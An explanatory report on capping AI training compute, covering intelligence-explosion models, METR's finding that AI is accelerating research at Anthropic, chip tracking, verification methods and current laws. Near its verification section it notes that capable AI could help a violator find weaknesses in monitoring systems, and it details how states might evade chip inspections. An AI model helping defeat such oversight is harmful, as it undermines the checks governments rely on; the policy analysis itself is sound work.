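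Chan and colleagues' illustrative model follows almost the same pattern, starting with a doubling that takes 4.5 months. If each doubling instead needs 2.5 times as much work as the last, progress slows and nine doublings take almost ten years. Research speeds up only if each doubling needs less than twice as much work as the last, because doubling efficiency only doubles the research effort, so automating all AI research is not enough by itself to cause an explosion.

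Economists write the model as an equation for the rate at which efficiency, A, improves:

rate of improvement = θ × A^φ × (research effort)^λ

Here θ is a constant, φ measures how past progress affects further progress, and λ, which is at most 1, accounts for effort wasted when many researchers work at once. If φ is below 1, each further percentage gain is harder to find than the last. When research effort grows in proportion to A, progress accelerates if φ + λ is greater than 1.

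*Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025), a paper for the research organisation Forethought, concludes from past returns to AI research that the loop could overcome diminishing returns. In a companion paper, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025), the loop's course depends on how much full automation speeds up research at the start, how quickly returns diminish and how far software is from its physical limits. The limits matter because, if the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes three-quarters as long as the one before, any number of doublings would fit within 18 months. Something must stop the process before then, and the model above does not include it.

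Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the condition already holds. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. They calculate that, with compute and human labour fixed, progress would accelerate on its own if each additional point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate from engineers' reports that the figure has been about 9% since coding agents appeared. Over ten points, a 15% gain per point compounds to a fourfold increase in productivity, and a 9% gain to a 2.4-fold increase. The 9% is a rough average, and they say the true figure has been rising, so they do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

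AI progress might also speed up only temporarily. Suppose training has two steps that each take half the computation, and AI learns to improve only one of them. Even if AI reduced that step's computation to zero, training would be only twice as efficient. AI is most likely to produce a temporary speedup on tasks where results take little computation to check, such as making existing code run faster. Finding a better architecture requires tests that use more computation.

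Better software is only one route to an intelligence explosion. *Three types of intelligence explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) also considers feedback through better AI hardware and through the whole chain of chip production. More capable AI also earns more money, which pays for more chips. A cap on chips would remove the part of the feedback that depends on buying more of them, even if it did nothing about software.

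### Whether thinking can replace experiments

The simple model leaves out experiments. If a fixed stock of chips limits how many test models automated researchers can train, most of the changes they propose may go untested.

How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If researchers' pay rises by 1% relative to the price of computing, and companies respond by using 2% more compute per researcher, the elasticity is 2. The two inputs can replace each other fairly well when the elasticity is above 1, but have to be used together when it is below 1.

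The table shows what happens to research effort when labour increases a hundredfold, experimental compute stays fixed and the two inputs start out equally important:

| Elasticity of substitution | Research effort with 100 times the labour | Maximum with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1× | 1× |
| 0.5 | 2× | 2× |
| 1 | 10× | no maximum |
| 2 | 30× | no maximum |

If the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute is 0.5, a million automated researchers would achieve barely more than a hundred would. At an elasticity of exactly 1, extra labour always helps, but the feedback loop is weaker. In the formula Tadepalli uses to study Anthropic, progress depends on labour to the power 0.55, so doubling the automated workforce raises research effort by only 46%. If each doubling of efficiency takes 1.5 times as much effort as the last, it then takes 2% longer, whereas it would take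 25% less time if research effort doubled with the workforce. The need for experiments can therefore make progress slow slightly instead of accelerating, even when labour and compute are moderately good substitutes.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over the period, so they examined how much the companies increased their compute per employee in response.

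In the baseline analysis, the elasticity of substitution between labour and research compute was 2.58. At that value, labour can readily replace compute, and a software explosion is possible if returns do not diminish too fast. Researchers might manage with less compute by choosing their experiments more carefully or by learning from smaller ones.

Whitfill and Wu then allowed for the growth of the models themselves. If useful experiments have to be nearly as large as the latest training run, research compute should be measured by how many such runs it can support. Near-frontier experiments became more expensive relative to researchers' pay over the decade, because training runs grew faster than computing got cheaper. With this change, the estimated elasticity was −0.10. Their model doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and at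 zero, extra researchers are useless without extra experiments. With any elasticity below 1, an explosion would require φ to exceed 1. Progress would then accelerate even with a constant number of human researchers, which they consider fairly implausible.

The data are too weak to choose between the two results. Whitfill and Wu did not know how much compute most of the companies spent on research, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. That makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant by assumption, and they warn that their second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. Their baseline estimate is also sensitive to how they calculated the price of compute, and a different method lowered the elasticity from 2.58 to 0.89. They describe the results of their checks as qualitatively similar, but these two values fall on opposite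 sides of the threshold that determines whether compute limits the explosion.

Eth and Davidson, researchers at Forethought, acknowledge that experiments take a lot of computing power and that training a model from scratch takes months, but think there are ways around both bottlenecks. Better algorithms reduce the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability, so a fixed stock of chips can run more experiments at that level. This helps less if researchers must keep testing at the frontier, because a company that uses its efficiency gains to train a more capable model with the same physical compute will need just as many chip-hours to repeat the run.

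Gundlach and colleagues provide some evidence that scale matters. Improvements that work best in large models can look modest in small ones, so a company limited to small experiments might overlook them. But the most important improvement they studied, the Transformer, would have been hard to miss, since it was about eight times as efficient as the LSTM even at the easier target in their small-scale tests.

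Past trends cannot show whether better software would defeat a cap, because compute and software improved together. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) forecasts how a slowdown in compute would affect the length of task that AI can complete. In its model, spending on compute drives algorithmic progress and a software-only explosion cannot happen. The model therefore shows what a cap would do if compute is essential, but not whether compute is essential. Also in 2025, Ho and Whitfill of Epoch AI raised the possibility of an experimental bottleneck, which Cunningham and colleagues still treat as an open question a year later.

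People may be a bottleneck as well. Tadepalli derives an upper limit on research capacity when AI can do only some of the tasks, even with unlimited effective compute:

maximum research capacity = human labour ÷ (1 − automated share)^(1/(1 − σ))

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between research tasks, and the formula applies when σ is below 1. If σ is 0.5 and AI can do half the tasks, research capacity is at most four times what people achieve alone. The maximum rises to 100 times if AI can do 90% of the tasks, and to 10,000 times at 99%. This protection disappears quickly as AI learns the last few tasks, but a shortage of experimental compute can persist after full automation.

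The bottleneck argument supports some caps much better than others. A company with 10²⁷ FLOP a year for research can run two experiments as large as Grok 4's training run. If the law limits every run to 10²⁴ FLOP, the same company can run a thousand experiments at the largest legal size. A training-run cap by itself therefore eases the shortage of experimental compute that is supposed to keep better software from defeating the cap. Limits on total chips or on research compute do not have this problem.

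### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best direct evidence on automated research comes from METR's study of Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the evaluators spent eleven weeks at the company, ending on 29 October, and together did the work of two and a half full-time staff. They held about 15 interviews and examined data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, which it used mostly for data analysis.

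METR's main measure was Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave figures between 1.1 and 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR's overall estimate was a twofold speed-up, but it would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3.

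*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident the current acceleration was not explained by faster growth in training compute. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. It guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors had probably played a larger part in late 2025.

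This is good evidence that AI can speed up AI research at a company that is free to add chips. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains why the effect on researchers must be much larger than twofold. Capability depends on training compute as well as software, so doubling the overall pace requires software to improve two to three times as fast. If labour and experiments are equally important to software progress, labour must become four to nine times as productive. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, suggests about tenfold after allowing for ideas getting harder to find. Anthropic staff informally report about twelvefold.

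METR cannot show how much of this would remain at a company whose compute had stopped growing. The Colossus 1 deal alone covers chips equal to about a quarter of what Anthropic was using in December 2025, and a company that can make such deals may never run short of experiments. If it could not add chips, the same tenfold increase in labour would make software progress 3.2 times as fast with an elasticity of 1, 1.8 times as fast with an elasticity of 0.5, and no faster with an elasticity of zero.

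Research compute could have contributed to the acceleration even if training compute did not. Tadepalli calculates that if Anthropic increased research compute in step with the boost from AI, labour would account for only 55% of the combined effect of labour and research compute, which would reduce AI's share from METR's 80% to 44%. This assumes that Anthropic could expand its research compute that freely, and METR's published figures are not enough to determine whether it did.

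The evidence that would help most is secret. METR says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the redactions include the analysis of bottlenecks. Cunningham and colleagues want companies to publish how they divide research spending among staff, experiments and automated researchers, because no data on spending on automated researchers are available. The compute disclosures that Larsen and Dean propose would supply part of this breakdown. A company could run a stronger test by holding its research compute constant for several months while introducing better models, and measuring whether its software still improved faster.

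### Lowering the cap, limiting experiments and restricting research

A government could offset better software by lowering the cap on training compute. If efficiency triples every year, the cap must fall by two-thirds each year to keep effective compute constant. A cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would fall to about 10²³ after two years and 10²² after 4.2 years. If efficiency rises tenfold a year, the cap would reach 10²² after two years.

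Enforcement gets harder as the limit falls, because smaller training runs need fewer chips. Sixteen H100s can complete a run of 10²² FLOP in less than three weeks, so inspectors would have to watch university departments and small companies as well as large data centres. Developers could also spread their training over many sites. As the limit fell, it would block more harmless models, while models that people had already trained would remain in use.

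Companies would lose far more from a lower cap on chips than from a lower cap on research compute, because the research cap would let them move the chips to other work. To cancel out a threefold gain in efficiency under a cap on chips, the owners of 20 million H100-equivalents would have to switch off more than 13 million in the first year, including chips that serve customers.

The regulator would also need to know how fast software was improving. If it cut the limit to a third each year and efficiency rose tenfold, permitted effective compute would still more than triple annually. If efficiency rose only 1.5-fold, the same cuts would halve permitted effective compute and needlessly ban many models. Companies' own data would improve the estimates, but the regulator would have to keep those data secret. Anthropic redacted this kind of information from METR's report because it could speed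 up other developers, so publishing it might weaken the cap faster.

Limiting experiments would slow software improvements, which is the purpose of a research-compute cap. Larsen and Dean estimate that such a cap could delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. It works best if experiments are hard to replace. If Whitfill and Wu's baseline is more accurate, automated researchers could make up for much of the loss by choosing experiments better, so the cap would also need to cover the chips that run the automated researchers, as Larsen and Dean's does.

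Small experiments would be almost impossible to stop. The scaling curves in Gundlach and colleagues' study begin at 10¹⁶ FLOP, which one H100 running at 40% of peak performs in 25 seconds. A strict limit on a company's total research compute would still force it to choose between many small tests and a few large ones. Society would also lose some safety research and useful products that depend on the same experiments.

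MIRI's proposed agreement goes furthest, because it restricts research into better algorithms as well as training. It needs this rule because MIRI's team chose the training limit for the methods available when the agreement begins. Even an imperfect restriction would help, since slowing efficiency gains from threefold to 1.5-fold a year would delay a hundredfold gain from 4.2 years to 11.4.

Restricting research on algorithms would harm many people who have no wish to build superintelligence. More efficient algorithms make AI cheaper to run and let universities and small companies train models they could not otherwise afford. Many of the changes that Gundlach and colleagues tested came from openly published research, and officials would have to decide in advance which such work was dangerous. Censoring it would restrict scientific freedom much more than counting chips does, and the American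 government's failure to contain the RSA algorithm suggests that censorship might not work.

Whether such a rule is enforceable depends partly on whether the most valuable discoveries need large experiments, which is disputed. If they do, inspectors can look for those experiments where they already monitor training. MIRI's agreement would let them refuse any run above 10²² FLOP that tested an unapproved technique. If small experiments are enough, a few people with sixteen unmonitored H100s could make important progress, with help from AI models that the agreement would leave in circulation. Inspectors would then have to watch researchers and what they ask AI to do. A state that continued the research in secret could save its improvements until it left the agreement, then start with more effective compute than any rival with the same number of chips.

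## Finding the chips and checking what they run

A compute limit works only if someone can find the chips, and most limits also require evidence of what the chips are running. To enforce a share cap, regulators need an accurate count of each holder's chips. To enforce a training-run cap, they also need to know that nobody has used those chips for a forbidden run. A research-compute cap is the hardest to check, because a model can use a chip in almost the same way whether it is answering customers or doing AI research.

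Company audits rely on a government that wants its rules to work. Under an agreement between rival states, inspectors must also consider that a government may be helping its companies cheat. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its research on this problem, it helps to know where the chips are, how their owners use them and what the resulting models can do.

### From the factory to the data centre

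Chips are easiest to count where they are made. Most AI chips are made with versions of one TSMC process, which probably only two or three plants can run. Two or three companies dominate the market for high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. Under Scher and colleagues' draft agreement, inspectors would follow these parts through testing, packaging and assembly into servers. Any plant that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

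Once a chip had left the factory, its owner would have to give at least 14 days' notice before moving it and get approval from the agreement's technical body. A broken chip would count as a working one until inspectors certified that it had been destroyed. Otherwise, owners could report working chips as broken and keep them.

Chips that companies sold before the agreement are harder to trace. Governments would order owners to declare them, then compare the declarations with several years of sales records from chip designers such as Nvidia, AMD and Huawei, and from server makers such as Dell. If sellers had shipped a million chips to a country and owners there declared 970,000, investigators would have 30,000 to look for.

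Each government would then have 120 days to give the technical body a register of its clusters, listing the chips' location, type, number and, where available, serial numbers. Governments would update their registers at least every 90 days. Owners would keep their chips but house them in declared data centres. A university with a small cluster might have to move it into a larger facility and use it remotely, as cloud customers already do.

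*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes how inspectors can check that chips stay at their registered locations. They can visit, count the chips and install security cameras, which requires no new technology. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) already uses more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals to monitor nuclear facilities.

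Alternatively, a chip could prove its location remotely by replying to messages from servers around the world. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a reply arrives four milliseconds after a server sends its message, the chip must be within 600 kilometres of the server. The chip signs its replies with a secret key, so the method fails if someone extracts the key and uses it elsewhere. Current chips would also need a software update to do this, and an owner who wanted to hide a chip's location could decline to install it.

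### Tracking chips or searching for buildings

Governments could also search for the data centres, since the largest stand out because of their size and power use. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies can probably find sites with as few as 10,000 H100-equivalents. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find.

Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than search for data centres. A search for large buildings might miss a training run spread across many small data centres, which is increasingly possible, and a state could hide a data centre from outsiders. Power use is only an indirect clue, because an aluminium smelter can use as much electricity as a data centre. The supply chain for chips is narrow, so inspectors can start from a list of chips made and sold. Scher and Thiergart would still look for hidden data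 centres as a check on the chip records.

Searching for buildings works better when the cap is higher. A site with 1,000 H100s, which satellites might miss, could break MIRI's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP within a month. The same site would need 79 years to reach Aguirre's limit of 10²⁷ FLOP. Breaking that limit within a year would take about 79,000 chips, and a single site of that size would be hard to hide.

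### The smallest cluster worth finding

Some clusters are too small to be worth monitoring. The largest number of chips that inspectors can ignore is:

chips = FLOP limit ÷ (useful speed of one chip × time allowed)

The draft agreement's cut-off is 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would take about two years to reach a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues assume that each chip works on 8-bit numbers at half its peak speed, or about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. At a more cautious 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, the cut-off could be about 40 chips.

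The rule treats chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, are connected by fast links or work together on a job. Three servers with eight H100s each, in the same building, would be over the limit. So would any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory, however slow the chips were. Scher and colleagues added the memory limit to make it harder to spread a forbidden training run over many small clusters.

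They also estimate how quickly governments could register clusters of each size:

| H100-equivalents in the cluster | Time to reach 10²² FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Registered by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2 minutes | 3 hours | day 1 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | day 1 |
| 1,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | day 10 |
| 100 | 28 hours | 117 days | day 100 |
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years | year 2 |
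| 1 | 117 days | 32 years | never |

On this schedule, inspectors would reach clusters of 1,000 chips or fewer at about the time those clusters could first complete a forbidden run. The largest sites could finish one within hours, so inspectors would have to be there on the first day. Most chips are in large data centres, so governments would register most of the world's compute quickly, though the last small clusters would take two years. The draft's deadline of 120 days therefore looks too short for clusters of 16 to 100 chips.

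The cut-off also has to fall as algorithms improve. If efficiency triples each year, in one year about five H100s will be able to do what 16 can do now, and in three years a single H100 will be able to do more than that. For a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP, the same two-year rule gives a cut-off of about 16,000 chips, which would take more than six years to fall to 16 at that rate.

### Checking use from outside the chip

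Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the inspectors' work into four tasks. They must check that:

- owners describe their computing jobs truthfully;
- those jobs obey the rules;
- known data centres are not running anything else;
- nobody has a hidden data centre.

A violator needs to get past only one of these checks. If three of them each catch a violation 95% of the time and the fourth catches it 40% of the time, a sensible violator will try to get past the fourth, so improving the other three would make little difference.

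Baker and colleagues designed their methods for activities that use thousands of chips for several months. Two thousand H100s working for three months perform about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, six times MIRI's cap of 10²⁴. Baker and colleagues' evidence that a cap can be enforced is therefore much stronger for a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP than for MIRI's.

The simplest check is for inspectors to confirm that the chips are switched off. Scher and colleagues would require this wherever no other method was good enough, but owners would lose all use of the chips. Keeping models available to the public means leaving some chips running, so inspectors have to distinguish permitted work from forbidden work.

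Limiting the links between chips could hinder large-scale training while still letting the chips serve customers. In ordinary large-scale training, groups of chips repeatedly exchange updates to the model's weights. For a model with 70 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, one full exchange is 140 gigabytes, which would take almost 19 minutes over a connection of one gigabit per second. An answer of a thousand tokens takes up only a few kilobytes, so the same connection could carry answers to many customers.

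Scher and Thiergart give the example of groups of 128 chips with fast links inside each group and very slow links to everything else. They think operators could set this up with minor changes to existing equipment, and inspectors would not need to see anyone's code. But a single group of 128 H100s running at 40% of peak could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about seven and a half months, so MIRI's cap would require smaller groups or additional checks. Slow links would also do little to stop automated research, since a model that writes research code sends out text, as a customer-service model does.

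Inspectors can learn more by repeating some of the work. During training, a developer regularly saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints. An inspector picks a checkpoint at random, repeats the training up to the next one and compares the result with the developer's. For inference, the inspector reruns a random sample of questions. The results may differ slightly even if the developer is honest, because the hardware introduces random variations.

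The number of samples an inspector needs depends on the share of the record that is false. If 1% of the training segments are false and rerunning a false segment always exposes it, 300 random samples have a 95% chance of including at least one. This is true whether the run has 10,000 segments or a million. Sampling works poorly when the false part is very small, so Baker and colleagues also suggest tests that need less computing power, which inspectors could apply to every segment.

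To check a developer's work by repeating it, inspectors need its weights, code and data, which a rival would most like to steal. Both sides would therefore have to trust the computers that do the checking. In one arrangement, the inspecting state supplies and secures the chips while the other state controls everything that leaves the building. Scher and Thiergart call such a facility "a tall order".

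Even a truthful record may be incomplete, so inspectors would also have to account for all the chip time. They could use each site's measured power use to estimate how much computing it had done, then compare the estimate with the declared jobs. The estimate is difficult because a chip may reach less than 1% of its peak speed on one job and about 90% on another.

Suppose a site has 10,000 H100s and an inspector reviews 90 days of work. The site has 21.6 million chip-hours available in that period, and a run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 700,000 of them, or 3.2%. An audit with an error of 5% could miss it. At a site with 100,000 chips, the same run would take only 0.3% of the chip-hours. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP would need three times as many chip-hours as the larger site has in 90 days, so a rough audit would be enough to rule it out there.

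### Guarantees built into hardware

Inspectors could learn most from the chips themselves. Secure boot lets a chip start only with approved system software, which could keep a signed record of every job, including the code, the data and the model. Confidential computing could let an inspector test a company's model without seeing the model's weights or showing the company the test. Several chip designers already offer versions of these features, but Baker and colleagues doubt that the features could withstand attacks by a determined state. In 2024, Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's technologies of this kind.

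If the flaws are in the physical design, software updates often cannot fix them. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. At the same price, replacing all 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 would cost $600 billion, although newer chips offer more performance for the money.

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, which Aarne and Petrie would use to support their balance of power agreements, avoid some of this cost. They use a separate secure processor beside the AI chip that can save snapshots of the chip's memory, compare them with the declared job and control which other chips the AI chip may connect to. A protective enclosure might destroy the chip if someone tampered with it. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips.

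Scher and colleagues cite a less optimistic 2024 estimate from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. The center expected ideal protections to take two to five years to develop if states might secretly try to defeat them, but thought less secure versions were possible within months. As of late 2025, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress and thought development would still take the full two to five years. They expected that fitting the finished devices to existing chips would take another year or two, provided governments already knew where the chips were.

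Some designs would also make the chips enforce the rules. A chip might slow down or stop unless it regularly received a new digital licence. This would make a hidden data centre much less useful, but whoever issued the licences could shut down a rival's AI industry. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any shutdown. Alternatively, the inspected state could issue its own licences while inspectors watch, so that the inspectors learn which chips are running but cannot stop them.

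States would also have to check the monitoring devices, which a supplier might have altered to spy on the owner or to ignore violations. Inspectors could take some apart at random. If they test one device in 1,000 and 1,000 are altered, the chance of finding at least one is:

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ = 63%

With 3,000 altered devices, the chance of finding at least one rises to 95%, and with only 100 it falls to about 10%. If each device monitored one chip, 1,000 altered devices would hide enough chips to break MIRI's cap in a month, so a 37% chance of missing them would be uncomfortably high. Breaking a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP within a year would take about 79,000 altered devices, and the same test would almost certainly find one. Some tests destroy the hardware they examine, and using such a test on one in every 1,000 of 20 million H100s would destroy 20,000 chips, worth about $600 million.

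### People as a source of evidence, and what is ready now

Large AI projects involve many people, any of whom might report a violation. OpenAI credited 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind credited 1,254 to Gemini. If each of 287 people independently had a 1% chance of reporting a secret project, the chance that at least one would report it would be 94%. A state would choose loyal staff and watch them closely, so the real figure could be much lower. If AI did most of the work and only 20 people knew about the project, the chance would be 18%, even if each person still had a 1% chance of reporting it.

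Baker and colleagues describe six sources of evidence that are largely independent of one another:

| Source of evidence | Readiness | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside AI chips | Needs research, and perhaps new chips | Current features are probably not secure enough |
| Devices that read data passing between chips | Needs research; some versions could fit existing chips | The strongest versions require redesigned hardware |
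| Power and other sensors, combined with repeated work | Needs research; could fit existing chips | Estimates are imprecise |
| Whistleblower programmes | Nearly ready | A violator may involve few people, all loyal |
| Interviews with staff | Nearly ready | Staff may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Already in use | Other states cannot easily check the findings |

They conclude that states could eventually be confident in a system that combined these sources, but that determined violators could probably get around the technical sources today. Precise monitoring might require making and installing millions of sensors, one for every AI chip. One sensor per rack of servers would be cheaper but less accurate. The devices that read data passing between chips could keep only a sample, because a complete record would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds or less.

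Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, are somewhat more optimistic. They find that states could verify many agreements without speculative technological advances, in some cases with existing hardware. One of their schemes would combine special-purpose monitoring devices in data centres with a jointly verified data centre for confidential checks. Building and installing all this would still take a major investment.

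Little money has gone into this research so far. Baker and colleagues identified $4.1 million in grants for flexible hardware guarantees in 2024, about the price of 140 H100s, and expected another $2 million to $10 million for a wider range of hardware mechanisms in 2025. The methods that states could use immediately are the least technical: counting chips, placing inspectors in data centres, protecting whistleblowers and switching off whatever they could not check.

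### What weakens verification

Smuggled chips may be missing from every official record. Scher and colleagues think smugglers had probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China by late 2025. At 40% of peak speed, 100,000 H100s working together could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in seven hours. Older chips bought legally can also be hard to trace, and lack any security features that designers add later. New chips may soon make up most of the world's compute, but the old ones can still do as much as before.

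The AI Futures Project's Plan A aims to track 98.5% of chips. If the world has 20 million H100-equivalents, that would leave 300,000 untracked. These would pose little danger if they were scattered among hobbyists, but a state that could use them all together could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in a little over two hours and 10²⁷ in about 96 days. The target is therefore adequate only if inspectors have good reason to think that no one holds most of the untracked chips. If the stock tripled, the same percentage would leave 900,000 H100-equivalents untracked.

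Distributed training makes scattered chips more dangerous by letting distant computers work on the same model. AI companies and independent groups keep publishing better methods. If we ignore the time lost to slow connections, five clusters of 16 H100s could complete a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP in a year, but a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would require about 5,000 clusters. Linking such clusters would break the rules in MIRI's draft agreement, but inspectors might not notice a group of five. The agreement would also restrict research into distributed training.

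If small clusters become useful enough, people might use ordinary consumer hardware instead of AI chips. Monitoring devices in data centres would not detect this. But a project that used thousands of home computers would probably need many participants, some of whom might reveal it. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor consumer computers and think it would be wrong to try.

More capable AI could help a violator by replacing staff who might have reported the project or by finding weaknesses in the monitoring systems. It could also help inspectors. An AI auditor could examine a company's code and data, design new tests as it worked and then have its memory erased, which is impossible with a human auditor. Both states would first have to trust the auditor, and Baker and colleagues say it is unclear when AI will be reliable enough.

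Some governments may also refuse to admit inspectors to military data centres. Scher and colleagues would allow less intrusive methods at sensitive sites, such as automated monitoring with limited access for foreign inspectors. This might persuade more states to join, but it would also give a state that wanted to cheat a reason to do so at those sites.

### How long governments have

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) examines how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI even if they all came to want restraint. Barnett, a researcher at MIRI, gives no date for this and says there are no clear points of no return. Governments might learn they had waited too long only after a dangerous model existed.

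Barnett sorts the threats by how easily governments could reverse them. Governments could replace monitoring devices that proved insecure, and a state that had refused inspections could later agree to them. It would be harder to recover chips that had spread across many countries, or to concentrate chip manufacturing again after more countries had learned to make chips. It would be almost impossible to reverse algorithmic progress or get rid of a dangerous model already trained.

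The weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte. A cluster at MIRI's cut-off has 1.28 terabytes of memory, so it could run one of these models without being inspected. No one knows how to prove that a developer has deleted every copy of a model, because training produces many copies. Barnett therefore wants governments to act before anyone trains a catastrophically dangerous model. The definition of such a model includes any model that could substantially help to build one. METR found that AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic, and AI that does this may already be close to meeting that part of the definition.

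Barnett cites estimates of algorithmic progress that range from threefold to 60-fold a year. MIRI's cut-off would last until one H100 became as useful for training as 16 are now, when inspectors would have to track individual chips. That would take two and a half years at a threefold rate, 14 months at tenfold and eight months at 60-fold. If restrictions on research slowed progress to 1.5-fold a year, it would take almost seven years. These calculations start from the capabilities that training with 10²⁴ FLOP produces today, and nobody knows whether those are the ones that matter.

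Some preparations would be useful even if governments never adopted a cap. Barnett recommends that governments locate existing chips, act against smuggling and require that new chips work only if they report their location. Governments could also limit direct sales to small buyers and encourage those buyers to rent chips in the cloud, which would keep the hardware in fewer places. Export controls on chipmaking equipment would help keep the supply chain narrow.

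### Whether tracking chips means mass surveillance

Opponents of chip regulation argue that it would lead to mass surveillance. Scher and colleagues accept that governments could misuse parts of their proposed agreement, including centralised data centres, monitored training and the tracking of researchers. But they argue that building superintelligence without an agreement carries a much greater risk of authoritarian rule, because it could leave between one and ten people in control of the most powerful technology ever made. They also point out that the American government already conducts extensive surveillance and inspects nuclear plants. The comparison with nuclear plants is reasonable, but citing existing surveillance is unlikely to reassure people who already object to it.

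A register of large clusters would reveal little about ordinary people. Very few individuals own $500,000 worth of AI chips, and a count of the chips in a data centre does not show what people type into a chatbot. Baker and colleagues would set the threshold much higher, at thousands of chips, partly to limit government intrusion.

Checking how people use AI is more intrusive. To repeat a sample of a model's answers, inspectors need the original questions, so companies would have to store private conversations. Secure computers could compare the results without showing anyone the conversations, but they still need work. Limits on the links between chips require no access to content, but a cap on research compute would require inspectors to know what a model was working on. Baker and colleagues also warn against developing more reliable lie detectors for staff interviews, because governments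 could abuse them.

The objection becomes stronger as algorithms improve. If a single graphics card could eventually train a dangerous model, a government would have to monitor home computers to keep enforcing its cap. Scher and colleagues want to prevent this by restricting research into better algorithms, which would require governments to keep track of the people able to do it. They estimate that there are thousands or tens of thousands of such people, far fewer than there are computer owners. But governments would have to interview these researchers about their work and forbid them to publish some of it.

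## Laws, treaties and responses to violations

Inspectors would need legal powers that no government has yet given them. In October 2026, at The Curve, an annual conference of AI executives, officials and researchers in Berkeley, several speakers said it may be necessary to limit how intelligent AI systems become. *Does intelligence need a hard cap?* (Newton, 2026) reports that enforcing such limits would require capabilities that do not exist, and that no single company or country could impose them.

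A country could cap the computing power its own companies use. The United States could restrict more compute this way than any other country, but no American statute clearly lets an agency set a cap. Export-control law lets the Commerce Department decide which chips leave the country, as it did under the AI Diffusion Rule, but not how American companies use their chips at home. To limit compute elsewhere, the United States would need a treaty or control over other countries' supply of chips.

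### What existing thresholds require

Three laws impose duties on developers above a compute threshold, but all three let a developer train as large a model as it likes:

| Law | Threshold | Main duties | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | Test the model, reduce its risks, secure it and report serious incidents | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
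| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations | Publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 15 days | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ operations | Publish a safety framework and report incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

Under the EU Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has crossed or will cross the threshold. The developer may argue that the model poses no systemic risk despite its size. The Commission can also make a developer restrict or withdraw a model, which is the closest any of the three laws comes to a ban. But this power covers only sales in Europe, so a company could keep using the model for its own research in California.

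California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. It counts the computing power used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards its threshold. Only developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue have to publish a framework. They must also send California summaries of the risks from using their models internally, which is where self-improvement would happen. The RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and lawmakers amended it to follow SB 53 closely.

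The American fines are small compared with the cost of training. At the rental prices Denain and Wu assume, and with chips running at 40% of peak speed, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs roughly $100 million to $200 million, so a fine of $1 million would add at most 1%. If a cap carried penalties of that size, developers could treat them as a fee for exceeding it.

### Bills in Congress and California

Three serious bills on frontier AI were before Congress in early December 2026, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system for testing advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

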